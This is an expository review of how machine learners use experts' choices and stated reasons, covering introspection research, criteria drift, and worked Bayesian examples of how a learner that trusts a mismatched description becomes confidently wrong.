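# Learning from experts who choose and explain: do their descriptions match their intent, and how can this be tested?

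## What is learning from a curator, and what does it take for granted?

Some machine-learning systems learn from a curator, meaning an expert who picks good items out of a larger pool and explains in words what made them good. The items may be paintings, research proposals or a chatbot's draft replies. The choices may be selections, rankings or scores, and the explanation may be a remark about one case, a general rule, a scoring rubric or a list of weights. The learner, meaning the system in training, uses both the choices and the explanations, and then has to choose among items the curator has never judged. This arrangement seems to have no settled name, so "learning from a curator" is just a description. The word "curator" also has other uses in the field. In *Near-Duplicate Image Selection Transfers Preferences in Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, the curators are models that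 select images for training other models.

As a first example, Covas (2025), in *Curating art exhibitions using machine learning*, tried to imitate the curators of the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. The museum's website archives its exhibitions since 2000, most with a title and a short overview text, and for about a third of them it also lists the works on show. Covas trained a model to produce the list of works from the title and text. A user could then type in the title and description of an exhibition that had never been held, and the model would choose works for it from the museum's catalogue of 484,956 objects.

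Of 1,009 distinct exhibitions, only 236 were usable, partly because Covas had to drop shows made up entirely of loans, which the catalogue does not include. Covas trained on 188 of them, checked the results on the other 48, and tried four designs in turn. The best used gpt-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, with further training on the exhibitions. The model generated lists of attributes such as department, artist, date and medium, and a matching step then found the closest catalogue entries. On the 48 exhibitions, 7.6% of the works selected this way had been in the actual exhibition. Chance would give about 0.009%, since an average exhibition held some 44 works out of nearly half a million. The model did much better at predicting the department (88% overlap) than the artist (43%). So exhibition texts do carry information about which works were shown, but the method relies on the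 stronger claim that they express what the curator intended.

Covas describes the overview text as giving "the purpose and essence of the exhibition" but does not discuss who wrote the texts, whether they were written before or after the selection, or how well they fit it. Covas also left out the curator's identity because there was too little data, so the models learn from many people's choices as if one person had made them. The person who writes a museum's text may also not be the one who chose the objects. In the Brooklyn Museum's *Connecting with Curators*, a post about the team that answers visitors' questions by text message, a staff member worries about how the team can convey "curatorial intent and institutional philosophy" in its replies. An exhibition text may well reflect the curator's thinking more closely than a chat reply does, but it is also meant to attract visitors, which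 is a different purpose from recording why each object was chosen.

One entry in the data illustrates the difficulty. The overview for *Sculpture and Decorative Arts of the Spanish Renaissance*, a show from 2000, opens with the museum's painted Spanish sculpture, its sacred reliefs and carved figures. The record lists eleven works, ten of them classified: four ceramics, three sculptures, two embroideries and one piece of silver. The jugs and bottles may have been included for the "diversity in the material culture" mentioned further down in the text, or sculpture may come first because visitors come for it. Training a model on this text and list doesn't give it a way to distinguish between these explanations. It learns only that texts like this one go with lists like this one.

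Other methods rely on words in the same way. Baig, Joren and Benton point out in *TASTE*, a benchmark of judgment about AI safety research, that developers use rubrics written by experts to grade and train models. Some developers also train models on a written list of principles. In these cases the words usually come first and the choices are supposed to follow them, whereas an exhibition text may be written after the choices are made. Recommender systems also use reasons given after the fact. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) collected 1.92 million candidate reasons and used automated judges to rate them for coherence, relevance, specificity, safety, grounding and consistency of polarity (roughly, whether praise goes with liking). It kept 187,532, but a reason can pass all of those checks and still not be why the viewer liked the item.

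*Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) is an earlier example of a related approach in robotics. People wore a camera and a microphone while they moved household objects and described what they were doing, with sentences such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". The system learned to recognise the goal by scoring the last frames of each demonstration above the first ones. This works only if the sentence accurately describes where the objects ended up. With cups and bottles it nearly always does, and anyone watching the video can check, but a curator's reasons are harder to check.

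### Intent, description and choice

A curator's *intent* is what she is trying to achieve by choosing. Nobody observes it directly, so the learner has to guess at it from her choices and descriptions. A *choice* is an observed selection, ranking or score, and criteria that a learner infers from choices are "revealed" criteria. A *description* is anything the curator says about her criteria.

Take a hospital librarian who buys novels for patients. She wants books that patients will finish. She says that she looks for short ones. Here are three of her decisions:

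| Pair | First book | Second book | Her pick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 pages, large print | 400 pages, small print | First |
| 2 | 180 pages, large print | 350 pages, small print | First |
| 3 | 160 pages, small print | 380 pages, large print | Second |

Her description fits her choices in the first two pairs, but so does "she picks the larger print", which she never mentioned. Even if she does choose by length, patients might give up on short, difficult novels and quickly finish long thrillers. Her description would then match her purchases, but neither would reflect what she is trying to achieve.

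The third pair is a conflict pair, meaning that the described criterion and a rival criterion favour different books. She takes the longer one. She may be wrong about herself and go by print size. She may go by length, as she says, but have misread the page count. Or she may want whatever is easy on a tired reader, and "short" was a rough way of putting it. The record is the same in all of these cases, so the disagreement alone does not show whether her description or her choice was mistaken.

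Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) note in *How to talk so AI will learn* that several reward functions (rules that give each option a score) can often explain the same observed behaviour. This is a good reason to want the expert's description as well as their choices. But a learner needs the description most when the choices don't show which of two criteria the expert used, and in those cases the choices can't be used to check the description.

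A high rate of agreement with experts can mean little, as a small pilot from the company Chance AI shows. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had three experts judge 250 pairs of items such as posters, logos, book covers and technical diagrams, using a fixed written rubric about craft, coherence and fit to the brief. The rule "always take the first" matched the experts' choices in 95.6% of the pairs, because the item they preferred was usually in the first position. A rule based only on a telltale word in the file names matched 91.2%. Both effects came from how the team had assembled the pairs, not from the experts, and shuffling the positions removes only the first. Someone who saw only the 95.6% score could easily have mistaken a rule about position for a rule about craft.

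### The matching assumption

A learner that uses a curator's words as evidence of what she wants is making an assumption, which can go by the name of the matching assumption: the description and the choices come from the same intent. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, supply a mathematical form for it, though they write about people guiding robots and not about curators. They treat many kinds of human behaviour as roughly rational choices in the light of one "intended reward", a function *r* that gives each option a score. If a person compares options A and B, then

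P(A | *r*) = exp(β *r*(A)) / [exp(β *r*(A)) + exp(β *r*(B))]

where β expresses how reliably the person takes the higher-scoring option. With scores of 2 and 1 and β = 1, the person picks the better option about 73% of the time. With β = 3 it is about 95%.

Language gets the same treatment. The model links each sentence *d* to the set of options that fit it, and the person is more likely to utter *d* the higher the average score of that set:

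P(*d* | *r*) ∝ exp(β × the average of *r* over the options that fit *d*)

If the slips in speaking and the slips in choosing are independent of each other, a learner with a set of choices *c* and a description *d* can multiply the two:

P(*r* | *c*, *d*) ∝ P(*r*) × P(*c* | *r*) × P(*d* | *r*)

The matching assumption is that the same *r* stands in both of the last two factors.

The formula allows for random error. A curator with a low β sometimes picks badly and describes her choices loosely, and the learner gives her evidence less weight. But the formula assumes that her descriptions come from *r*, when they might come from a different function *r*′, such as her theory of her own taste. Random errors tend to cancel out as cases accumulate, but a steady difference between *r* and *r*′ remains, so more descriptions from the same curator only make the learner more confident in a wrong answer.

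Researchers who model language this way often state their assumptions. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), the speaker's utterances depend on the same reward function that determines which actions are good. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (2021), Nguyen, Misra and colleagues train an agent using a teacher's descriptions of what it has just done, and they offer theoretical guarantees "under certain assumptions about the teacher and the environment". Sumers and colleagues assume a cooperative speaker who knows the true rewards and whose words mean the same to speaker and listener. They add that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences. The general term for this problem is misspecification, a mismatch between the process that a learner assumes produced its data and the process that did.

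### Six ways for it to fail

For a real curator the matching assumption breaks down into six conditions, and any one of them can fail while the other five hold.

Learning from a curator assumes that she knows her own criteria. According to *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* (2021), an artist who prints one picture from an image generator's practically endless supply may not know why she chose it, or may be unable to explain. People outside their own field have a related problem. The simulated shopper in *Beyond expert users* (2026) can have a definite preference about a product feature but be unable to express it until the sales agent has explained the feature in at least a paragraph.

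The curator also has to report her criteria sincerely. Suppose a scientist on a grants panel votes down a proposal because it comes from a competitor, but writes that the sample was too small. The scientist knows the real reason and the written explanation is clear, but a learner that takes it at face value will start marking down small samples.

Even an honest and helpful speaker leaves things out, which makes completeness hard to achieve. Sumers and colleagues imagine a guide teaching someone to forage for mushrooms. Each descriptive message gives the value of one feature, for example that blue is worth −2, and with six features and five possible values there are thirty such messages. In their simulation, a nearly ideal guide who expects the forager to work alone for a long time talks about green mushrooms, since that is the most useful single fact across all the patches the forager might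 meet. The guide does not mention blue, although blue is strongly negative. The message is true, but a forager who took it for all of the guide's criteria would have no reason to avoid blue mushrooms. A listener who asks why the guide chose this message over the other twenty-nine can infer some of what was left out, if the listener's assumptions about the guide are correct.

Rubrics can have gaps of the same kind, because a list of criteria without weights still leaves much of the judgment to the person using it. In a study by Baig and colleagues, ten safety researchers scored research proposals under a shared rubric, and 21% of the disagreements that surfaced in their discussions came from differences in how they valued importance, tractability and novelty or combined them into a verdict.

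The learner also has to read the words as the curator means them. Covas tested the exhibition models with an invented show of still lifes called "The First Impressionists in Paris". The request would have been clear enough to a human curator, but one of the weaker models, after long training, returned sixteen paintings, including six by van Gogh, four by Seurat, and none by Monet or Pissarro. All sixteen dated from the 1880s or 1890, whereas Impressionism began around 1860, and van Gogh and Seurat belong to the movements that came after it. Covas had made the test hard on purpose. In the training texts, the word "impressionist" occurred only in connection with a single exhibition about Neo-Impressionism, and the model may have picked up its sense of the word there.

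The curator's criteria must also stay the same between describing and choosing. The researchers in the *TASTE* study scored and commented on proposals on their own, met in pairs to discuss their disagreements, and then revised their feedback. Some revisions will have corrected mistakes, while others may reflect a changed view of what makes a proposal good. Baig and colleagues compare judgments only within the same round. A learner that combined comments from before the discussion with scores from after it would be matching sincere reasons to choices they no longer explained.

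Last, the curator has to apply her criteria correctly when she chooses. In the same discussions, 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 9% because one of them did not know of relevant earlier work. These percentages are approximate because a language model sorted the transcripts into categories. Suppose a researcher values tractable projects and says so, but gives a tractable project a low score because she has misunderstood its method. A learner that always favors people's choices over their descriptions would discard her accurate description and train on her mistaken score.

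## Why would a sincere expert's description differ from the expert's choices?

A curator can be honest, skilled and careful and still give reasons that had little to do with her choices. Psychologists have studied how this happens since at least the 1970s, but mostly in students, shoppers and, more recently, paid online workers making small decisions, so some of the evidence probably overstates the problem for experts. But where long practice causes the problem, it may be worse for experts than for beginners.

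### Limited access to one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Yet nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

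People also make the opposite mistake of citing influences that had no detectable effect on them. In another of these studies, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact.

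Nisbett and Wilson think that people in these situations work out what would plausibly cause such a reaction and report that, rather than looking back at what went on in their minds. A messy crib seems likely to upset a reader, while position on a table doesn't seem like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings.

If this is right, an outsider should be able to guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can report them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced them. Outsiders who never saw the file guessed how such facts would influence someone. The table gives the correlations,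 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Quality judged | Readers' reports vs the facts' actual effects | Readers' reports vs outsiders' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

Both the readers and the outsiders were right about intelligence. The outsiders' guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects, because everybody knows that good grades make a person seem clever. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports were close to useless but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. So a description can be accurate without any self-knowledge. A learner gets little information about this particular curator from a description that any outsider could have written, even if it is true of her.

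Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that in some of the studies the factor people named may have mattered more than the one the researchers varied. They also acknowledge picking situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their subjects' reports. Other psychologists later objected to some of the statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed the job-file experiment, they found evidence that the readers did have access to their own reasons. The studies are good evidence that people can be sincerely wrong about why they chose something, but they don't give an error rate that anyone could apply to a museum curator or a grant reviewer.

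### Reasons for choices people did not make

The stocking study compares groups, so it cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to show this for individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

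People noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Even people with unlimited time and dissimilar faces to choose between noticed no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened.

Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for swapped faces and the reasons they gave for faces they had chosen. Some reasons could only have come from the swapped photograph. For example, one participant who had picked a blonde woman explained the choice by saying she liked dark hair. A few could only have come from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the face in the person's hand was solemn, so the original reasons sometimes survived the swap.

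The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a confident, detailed reason may be invented. They raise the possibility that people also invent reasons for their ordinary choices, but the experiment can't settle that. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they present the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research, which many had cited but, in their view, nobody had built on.

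Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with the kind of task developers use to train chatbots. Fifty workers from the online platform Prolific each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of the pairs, they saw the reply they had rejected, labeled as their selection, and were asked to justify the choice. In 91% of these 200 trials, the worker did not object. One worker had chosen a reply that attributed the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it for "specific and accurate information".

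The 91% probably overstates how many workers were fooled. Wu used language models to code the workers' answers, and counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said they had not picked that reply. Some justifications described the original reply even though the worker had not reported a swap, and 40% of the workers showed some awareness of the swaps at some point. A worker who notices a swap and keeps quiet produces the same training data as one who misses it, so Wu argues that the difference doesn't matter. It does matter for the question of whether people know their own reasons. These workers were also judging unfamiliar text on subjects they may not have cared about. An expert who knows the items well would probably catch more swaps, though neither experiment tested experts.

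### Skill that has become automatic

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles and tell similar faces apart without being able to say how. Nisbett and Wilson cite Polanyi with approval and add that people also sometimes tell more than they can know.

Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* that skill is hard to put into words because people can report only what passes through short-term memory, a small store for whatever they are attending to at the moment. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to hold intermediate results there, such as 315 for 7 times 45, and can report them. Someone who adds 3 and 4 gets the answer straight from long-term memory, with no intermediate steps to report. With long practice, people do a task much faster, and its steps stop passing through short-term memory, so they can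 no longer report them.

An experiment by Dean and Martin in 1966 fits this account. People learned lists of paired items, and a majority said they had used at least one linking item from an earlier list to remember a pair. A group that practised the final list for ten extra rounds reported fewer such links. If the same thing happens over a career, a senior curator may be less able to explain her choices than she was as a trainee, although she chooses better. If asked for a rule, she may repeat the one her teachers gave her. Anyone who interviews specialists and turns their rules into a program, as the makers of expert systems did, could therefore end up with a program that works as a beginner would.

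An expert may also choose without following a rule. In experiments from 1932, Smoke found that 20% to 25% of the definitions given by people who had learned a concept were faulty, usually because they were too broad. Nearly all of these people could still draw two correct examples. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people can pick out the right cases by comparing them with examples they remember. A curator who works this way has no rule to report, so if a learner insists on one, the curator will have to make it up, and it will probably be too broad.

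### Criteria that form during the judging

Sometimes an expert describes her criteria before she has settled on them. An editor who grades machine-written summaries may start with "accurate and short". After grading thirty, she reads one that meets both criteria but is copied word for word from the source, and she realises that copying bothers her. Her written criteria no longer cover everything she wants, and her first thirty grades may not fit her new criteria.

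Shankar and colleagues named this effect *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people who use language models to grade other models' outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) applies the idea to scoring. Many grading tools have users state their criteria at the start, although users discover and revise them as they read the outputs. The paper's tool, Attune, draws on the idea that criteria should come from the scored items. A user has to compare items to find what those with the same score share and how they differ from the rest, and the resulting rules have to account for every item.

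*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) covers a longer period, with people rating research ideas in two waves. After the first wave, the researchers fitted an automatic evaluator to the human scores, including how much each quality counted towards the overall rating, and used it to tune a system that generates ideas. If the raters' criteria had stayed the same, the system's second-wave ideas should have earned higher ratings. But either the ideas or the raters could have changed the ratings, so the researchers had to correct for drift in the raters' judgment before they could tell whether the system had improved.

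People may not notice when their criteria change. Bem and McConnell (1970), whose experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, had students write essays against their own views under conditions that tend to shift opinions. They then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier. The students' opinions had changed substantially, but the students reported that they had held their new opinions all along. Similarly, a curator could sincerely describe her present criteria as the ones behind last year's choices.

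Timing may also affect how complete a description is. In concept-learning experiments from the 1970s that Ericsson and Simon review, people wrote down the rule they were using to sort a set of items, and later they and others sorted the items again from the written rule. The two sortings nearly matched when the rule was written at the start or after the person had mastered the concept. Rules written halfway through were longer and led to more discrepancies. The experimenter attributed this to the difficulty of putting a half-formed, complicated idea into words. A curator may therefore write her longest and least usable explanations while she is still working out what she wants.

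### Reasons chosen for an audience

Experts can mislead a learner without lying when only some kinds of reasons are acceptable. A judge's written reasons have to rest on the law, and an official who turns down an application has to name a ground that the rules allow. Either can pick, from several true reasons, the one that the reader will accept, and leave out a hunch that influenced the decision more.

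The laboratory evidence on this is indirect. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways to find out whether someone used a particular intermediate step, X, to solve a problem. An experimenter can ask "Did you use X?", ask "Did you use any such steps, and if so which?", or let the person talk and wait for X to come up. A mention of X is the strongest evidence when it comes up without a question. People can answer "yes" to the first question without remembering the problem at all, and from the second they can tell what kind of answer the experimenter wants and may try to guess it. A form that asks a reviewer to comment on originality has the same weakness, since she will comment on it whether or not it affected her score.

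Experts may filter their reasons further when they write them down. Silveira (1972) gave people a creativity test and found that those who answered aloud gave noticeably more responses than those who wrote, and different ones. Ericsson and Simon report that those who wrote also evaluated and censored their responses. A creativity test is only weak evidence about court judgments or grant reviews, but experts usually give their reasons in writing, often to people who can hold them to account.

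### Words that people read differently

A description can be true and complete in the curator's own vocabulary and still mislead a reader. People write notes for themselves in a private shorthand. Rewriting it so others can follow takes extra work, which a busy curator may skip.

Even the person who wrote a description may later forget what it left out. In the concept-learning experiments, people sorted items from their own written rules a week later, and strangers sorted the same items from the same rules. The writers' new sortings resembled the strangers' sortings more than their own original ones. All the sortings were fairly similar, so the loss was small, but it suggests that the writers had known something in the first session that they hadn't written down.

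People can seem to break their own stated rules when someone else reads those rules differently, as an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp shows. They rewarded people for stating the correct rule for sorting illustrated cards. People stated a correct or closely related rule on 92.8% of the trials but placed the card correctly on only 76.8%, and the experimenters concluded that what people say can differ from what they do. Dulany and O'Connell (1963) repeated the work and found that the rules were ambiguous for the pictures on the cards. When they told newcomers the correct rules, the newcomers misplaced just as many cards. In their detailed analysis, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. People had almost always followed their rules as they understood them, but the experimenters had understood the rules differently.

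When the reader is a language model, the failure can be much worse. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) started with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health questions with grading criteria. The researchers kept each conversation and answer the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so the judging model should have reversed its verdict every time. It did so for only 16.8% of the answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. If a learner built on such a judge disagrees with a curator's choices, it would be a mistake to blame her description before checking that the learner follows it.

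### Are reports made while thinking more reliable?

Ericsson and Simon accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but reject the conclusion that verbal reports have little value. In their view, people report accurately when they read out what is in short-term memory, and unreliably when they have to reconstruct what must have happened. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed led people to reconstruct, because the questions came too late, could be answered from general knowledge, or concerned things that had never been in memory, such as how a reader would have reacted to a version of a story they hadn't read.

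Reports made under better conditions closely match people's choices. In a study by Schwartz (1966), people gave a reason for each card they placed, and the reason matched the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. After a series of sorting problems, Frankel, Levine and Karpf (1970) asked people what they had based their answers on, and their descriptions accounted for more than 90% of the responses.

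This defence covers some of the descriptions that a learner might use. It applies best when a curator says whatever comes into her head as she looks through the items. It applies nearly as well to a note made immediately after a choice, if the note records what she was thinking. It doesn't cover a general rule she states after a hundred choices, a list of weights, or her answer to "would you have taken it if it had been smaller?", because she has to infer all of these. An exhibition text written for visitors is even further from what she was thinking as she chose. A rubric written in advance isn't a report of past thinking, and whether she follows it is a separate question.

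The defence has limits even in the best case. The people in these experiments were mostly testing explicit ideas, such as "small yellow circle", that were easy to put into words. Ericsson and Simon allow that reports may fall short for complicated pictures, which many curators judge. A report of what someone was attending to also leaves out influences she wasn't attending to. The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so asking them to think aloud would not have revealed its influence. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who called such a record "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

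The shoppers and the people who chose between faces gave wrong reasons even when explaining one specific choice seconds after making it. The interviewers had asked them why they chose as they did, and Ericsson and Simon note that a person may not have access to her reasons even when she has access to her thoughts. A better question would be "What were you thinking as you looked at them?" Asking for an explanation can also change how people do the task, while thinking aloud mostly just slows them down.

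### The same choice for different reasons

Experts who make the same choice may explain it differently. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, using a simple language task. Annotators read two sentences, decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote why. A trained coder then sorted the explanations into eight types, such as pointing out that the first sentence doesn't mention something or relying on background knowledge.

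The researchers measured how much the annotators' types of explanation overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the VariErr dataset, the overlap was 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label and 0.56 when they split two against two. In the LiveNLI dataset, it was 0.62 when they all agreed and 0.60 when they split evenly, so agreement on the label was almost no guide to agreement on the reason. Annotators who chose different labels also sometimes gave the same type of reason. Some of the mismatch must come from how the explanations were sorted into types, since a second coder did not always choose the same type as the first. An annotator may also have seen two good reasons and written down only one. Even so, a learner that pools the explanations of experts who agree could end up with a set of criteria that none of them holds.

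The differences between people are partly stable. One LiveNLI annotator relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise the four VariErr annotators from their labels and explanations. After the researchers removed much of the influence of the sentences being annotated, the program named the right annotator 57.3% of the time from a single annotation, where chance is 25%, and 96.4% of the time from 50 annotations by the same person.

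So a learner would need many explanations from one curator before it could separate her habits from the content of the items. But her habits in explaining may not be criteria she uses to choose. The VariErr annotators also differed in how long their explanations were and how often they used the first person or words such as "might". A learner trained on a curator's explanations could imitate such habits well enough that her colleagues would take its explanations for hers, without getting any better at predicting her choices.

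## How does trusting the description lead a learner astray?

Suppose a curator says she selects research proposals for their novelty, but her choices depend on something else, such as how likely a project is to work. A learner that combines her words and her choices by the ordinary rules of probability will make a predictable error, and we can calculate its size in a small example.

### One set of criteria for two kinds of evidence

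With several choices and several descriptions, the earlier formula for combining a curator's choices and words becomes:

P(θ | choices, descriptions) ∝ P(θ) × ∏ P(choiceᵢ | θ) × ∏ P(descriptionⱼ | θ)

Here θ (theta) is one hypothesis about what she wants, and replaces the reward function *r*. P(θ) is the learner's confidence in that hypothesis before seeing any evidence. P(choiceᵢ | θ) and P(descriptionⱼ | θ) are the probabilities that she would make her *i*-th choice and give her *j*-th description if θ were true. The sign ∏ means that the learner multiplies these probabilities together over all the choices or all the descriptions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for each hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 1. The left-hand side is its confidence in θ after seeing all the evidence.

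Using the same θ in every factor is the matching assumption. Multiplying the factors also assumes that, once θ is fixed, no piece of evidence makes any other piece more or less likely. A learner who assumes this gives her tenth remark as much weight as her first.

Now suppose the curator chooses using one set of criteria, θ₁, but describes her choices using another, θ₂. The learner considers the hypotheses that she uses θ₁ for both or θ₂ for both, but not that she uses a different one for each. Its model is misspecified because it leaves out the true hypothesis, so no amount of evidence can lead the learner to it.

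### A curator who says "novelty" and picks feasibility

Suppose a learner gives even odds to two hypotheses, that an expert wants novel proposals or that she wants feasible ones. It assumes that each of her choices follows her true criterion with probability 0.8 and that her description names it with probability 0.95. She describes her criterion as "novelty", but whenever one proposal in a pair is more novel and the other more feasible, she chooses the more feasible one.

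Her description is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if she wants novelty as if she wants feasibility. Each choice is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if she wants feasibility. After one description and one choice, the odds are 19 to 4 in favour of novelty, a probability of 0.83. A second choice brings the odds to 19 to 16, or 0.54, and a third to 19 to 64, or 0.23. Three choices therefore outweigh one misleading description, and the learner comes to favour feasibility.

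Both hypotheses behind the figure of 0.54 explain the evidence badly. If she wants novelty, the probability of this description and these two choices is 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.038. If she wants feasibility, it is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. Had her words and choices agreed, one of the hypotheses would have given 0.608. Scaling the results to add up to 1 hides the poor fit, so 0.54 looks like ordinary uncertainty between two good explanations. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) point out in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* that when two sources conflict because the learner has a wrong model of one of them, every hypothesis fits badly and the scaled result is likely to be garbage.

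### The same reason counted again and again

Suppose the selection form asks for a reason with every choice, and the expert writes "novelty" each time. If the learner counts each repetition as new evidence, it multiplies the odds for novelty by 19/4 every round.

| Choices so far, all feasible | Belief in novelty, description counted once | Belief in novelty, description counted every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
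| 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.998 |

The learner's error grows with more data. After ten rounds, the learner's odds favor novelty by nearly six million to one, although the expert has chosen the feasible proposal every time.

The repetitions aren't independent because they have a common cause. If she wrote "novelty" the first time because she has a mistaken theory of her own taste, she will write it again for the same reason. A careful learner would ask how likely the second "novelty" is, given that she has already written the first. If she would repeat herself whatever she really wanted, the repetition is equally likely under both hypotheses and should not change the odds, as in the middle column. Many real cases fall between this and full independence. A curator who looks at each proposal afresh and could have written something different supplies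 some new information each time, though less than the formula assumes.

With one description per choice, the learner becomes certain that whichever source it initially rated more reliable is right. If it had assumed that descriptions are right with probability 0.75, each description would favor novelty 3 to 1, each choice would favor feasibility 4 to 1, and the same record would make it certain of feasibility. A number that a developer picked before seeing any data can therefore determine the result. The example also understates the problem, because this curator always follows feasibility. If she did so only 80% of the time, as the learner expects, she would sometimes choose the novel proposal by accident, and the false belief would usually grow faster.

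The example follows a general rule. Under standard conditions, a learner with a correct model converges on the true answer as data accumulates. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that a learner with a misspecified model converges on whichever of its hypotheses is nearest to the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly a hypothesis predicts what actually happens. In each round, the novelty hypothesis gives the curator's behaviour a probability of 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the feasibility hypothesis gives it 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Novelty is nearer, so the learner moves towards it, even though that hypothesis gets every choice wrong. More data reduces the effect of a poor starting guess, but generally doesn't remove the effect of misspecification. The learner's stated margin of error also no longer reliably shows how far off it may be.

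### How the error stays hidden

Only conflict pairs, where one proposal is more novel and the other is more feasible, can correct this learner. When one proposal is both more novel and more feasible, both hypotheses predict the same choice, so the odds don't change. If the more novel proposals in the pool are always the more feasible ones too, then after the expert gives "novelty" as the reason once, the learner's belief stays at 0.95 however many more choices it observes.

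A few conflict pairs may not be enough to reveal the problem. Suppose one proposal is better on both counts in 95 pairs out of 100, and the curator chooses the more feasible proposal with probability 0.8. A learner that predicts by novelty will match 77% of her choices, and one that predicts by feasibility will match 80%. In a test on 100 choices kept back from training, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. If a new call for proposals then attracts more speculative work, and half the pairs are conflict pairs, the feasibility learner will still match 80% of her choices, but the novelty learner will match only 50%.

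Krasheninnikov and colleagues draw the same distinction for robots. If a robot learns to bake a cake in one kitchen and will only ever work there, two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in that kitchen are equally good. A new kitchen may offer options that never came up in training, and the two reward functions can then lead to different behaviour. A curator's learner is nearly always in the position of the robot in a new kitchen, because she trains it to judge items she hasn't seen.

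The learner's own selections can make the problem worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture, α*q* + (1 − α)*s*, where *q* is how acceptable an option truly is, *s* is a feature that earned reward in the training data but doesn't matter in itself, and α is the share of the learned reward that is right. A system trained on this reward shifts its output towards high-scoring options by multiplying each option's original probability by exp(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means a stronger shift.

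Suppose a system produces two kinds of proposal equally often. The solid kind is acceptable 80% of the time and has none of the irrelevant feature (*s* = 0). The flashy kind is acceptable 50% of the time and has the feature in full (*s* = 1). With α = 0.6, more than half of the learned reward's weight is on acceptability, but the reward is still 0.48 for the solid kind and 0.70 for the flashy kind. After training on this reward with λ = 0.1, the system produces the flashy kind about 90% of the time, and the share of acceptable proposals falls from 65% to 53%.

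A learner that decides what the curator sees may also prevent its own errors from being corrected. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses a learner with two possible actions and two models of the world, both wrong. If each model fits the results of the action it recommends better than the other model does, the learner eventually settles on one model for good, and chance and the order of early results determine which. In one of the paper's examples, a firm permanently adopts a pricing rule that may be wrong. In the opposite case, each model fits badly when the learner acts on it, so the learner's belief never settles, which may be easier to notice.

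A lock-in like the firm's could occur if the learner drew up the curator's shortlists. Because it treated novelty as her criterion, it would send her mostly novel proposals. She would have few chances to reject a novel proposal for a more feasible one, and she would cite novelty each time she approved one.

### What a truthful description is worth

Descriptions are still useful. In the example, a true description counts for slightly more than two choices in conflict pairs, since 19 is a little over 4 × 4. Other choices don't help, so if one pair in twenty is a conflict pair, the learner would have to watch about 40 choices to learn as much as it can from one true description. If there are no conflict pairs, the learner can't learn the same thing from choices, however many it watches.

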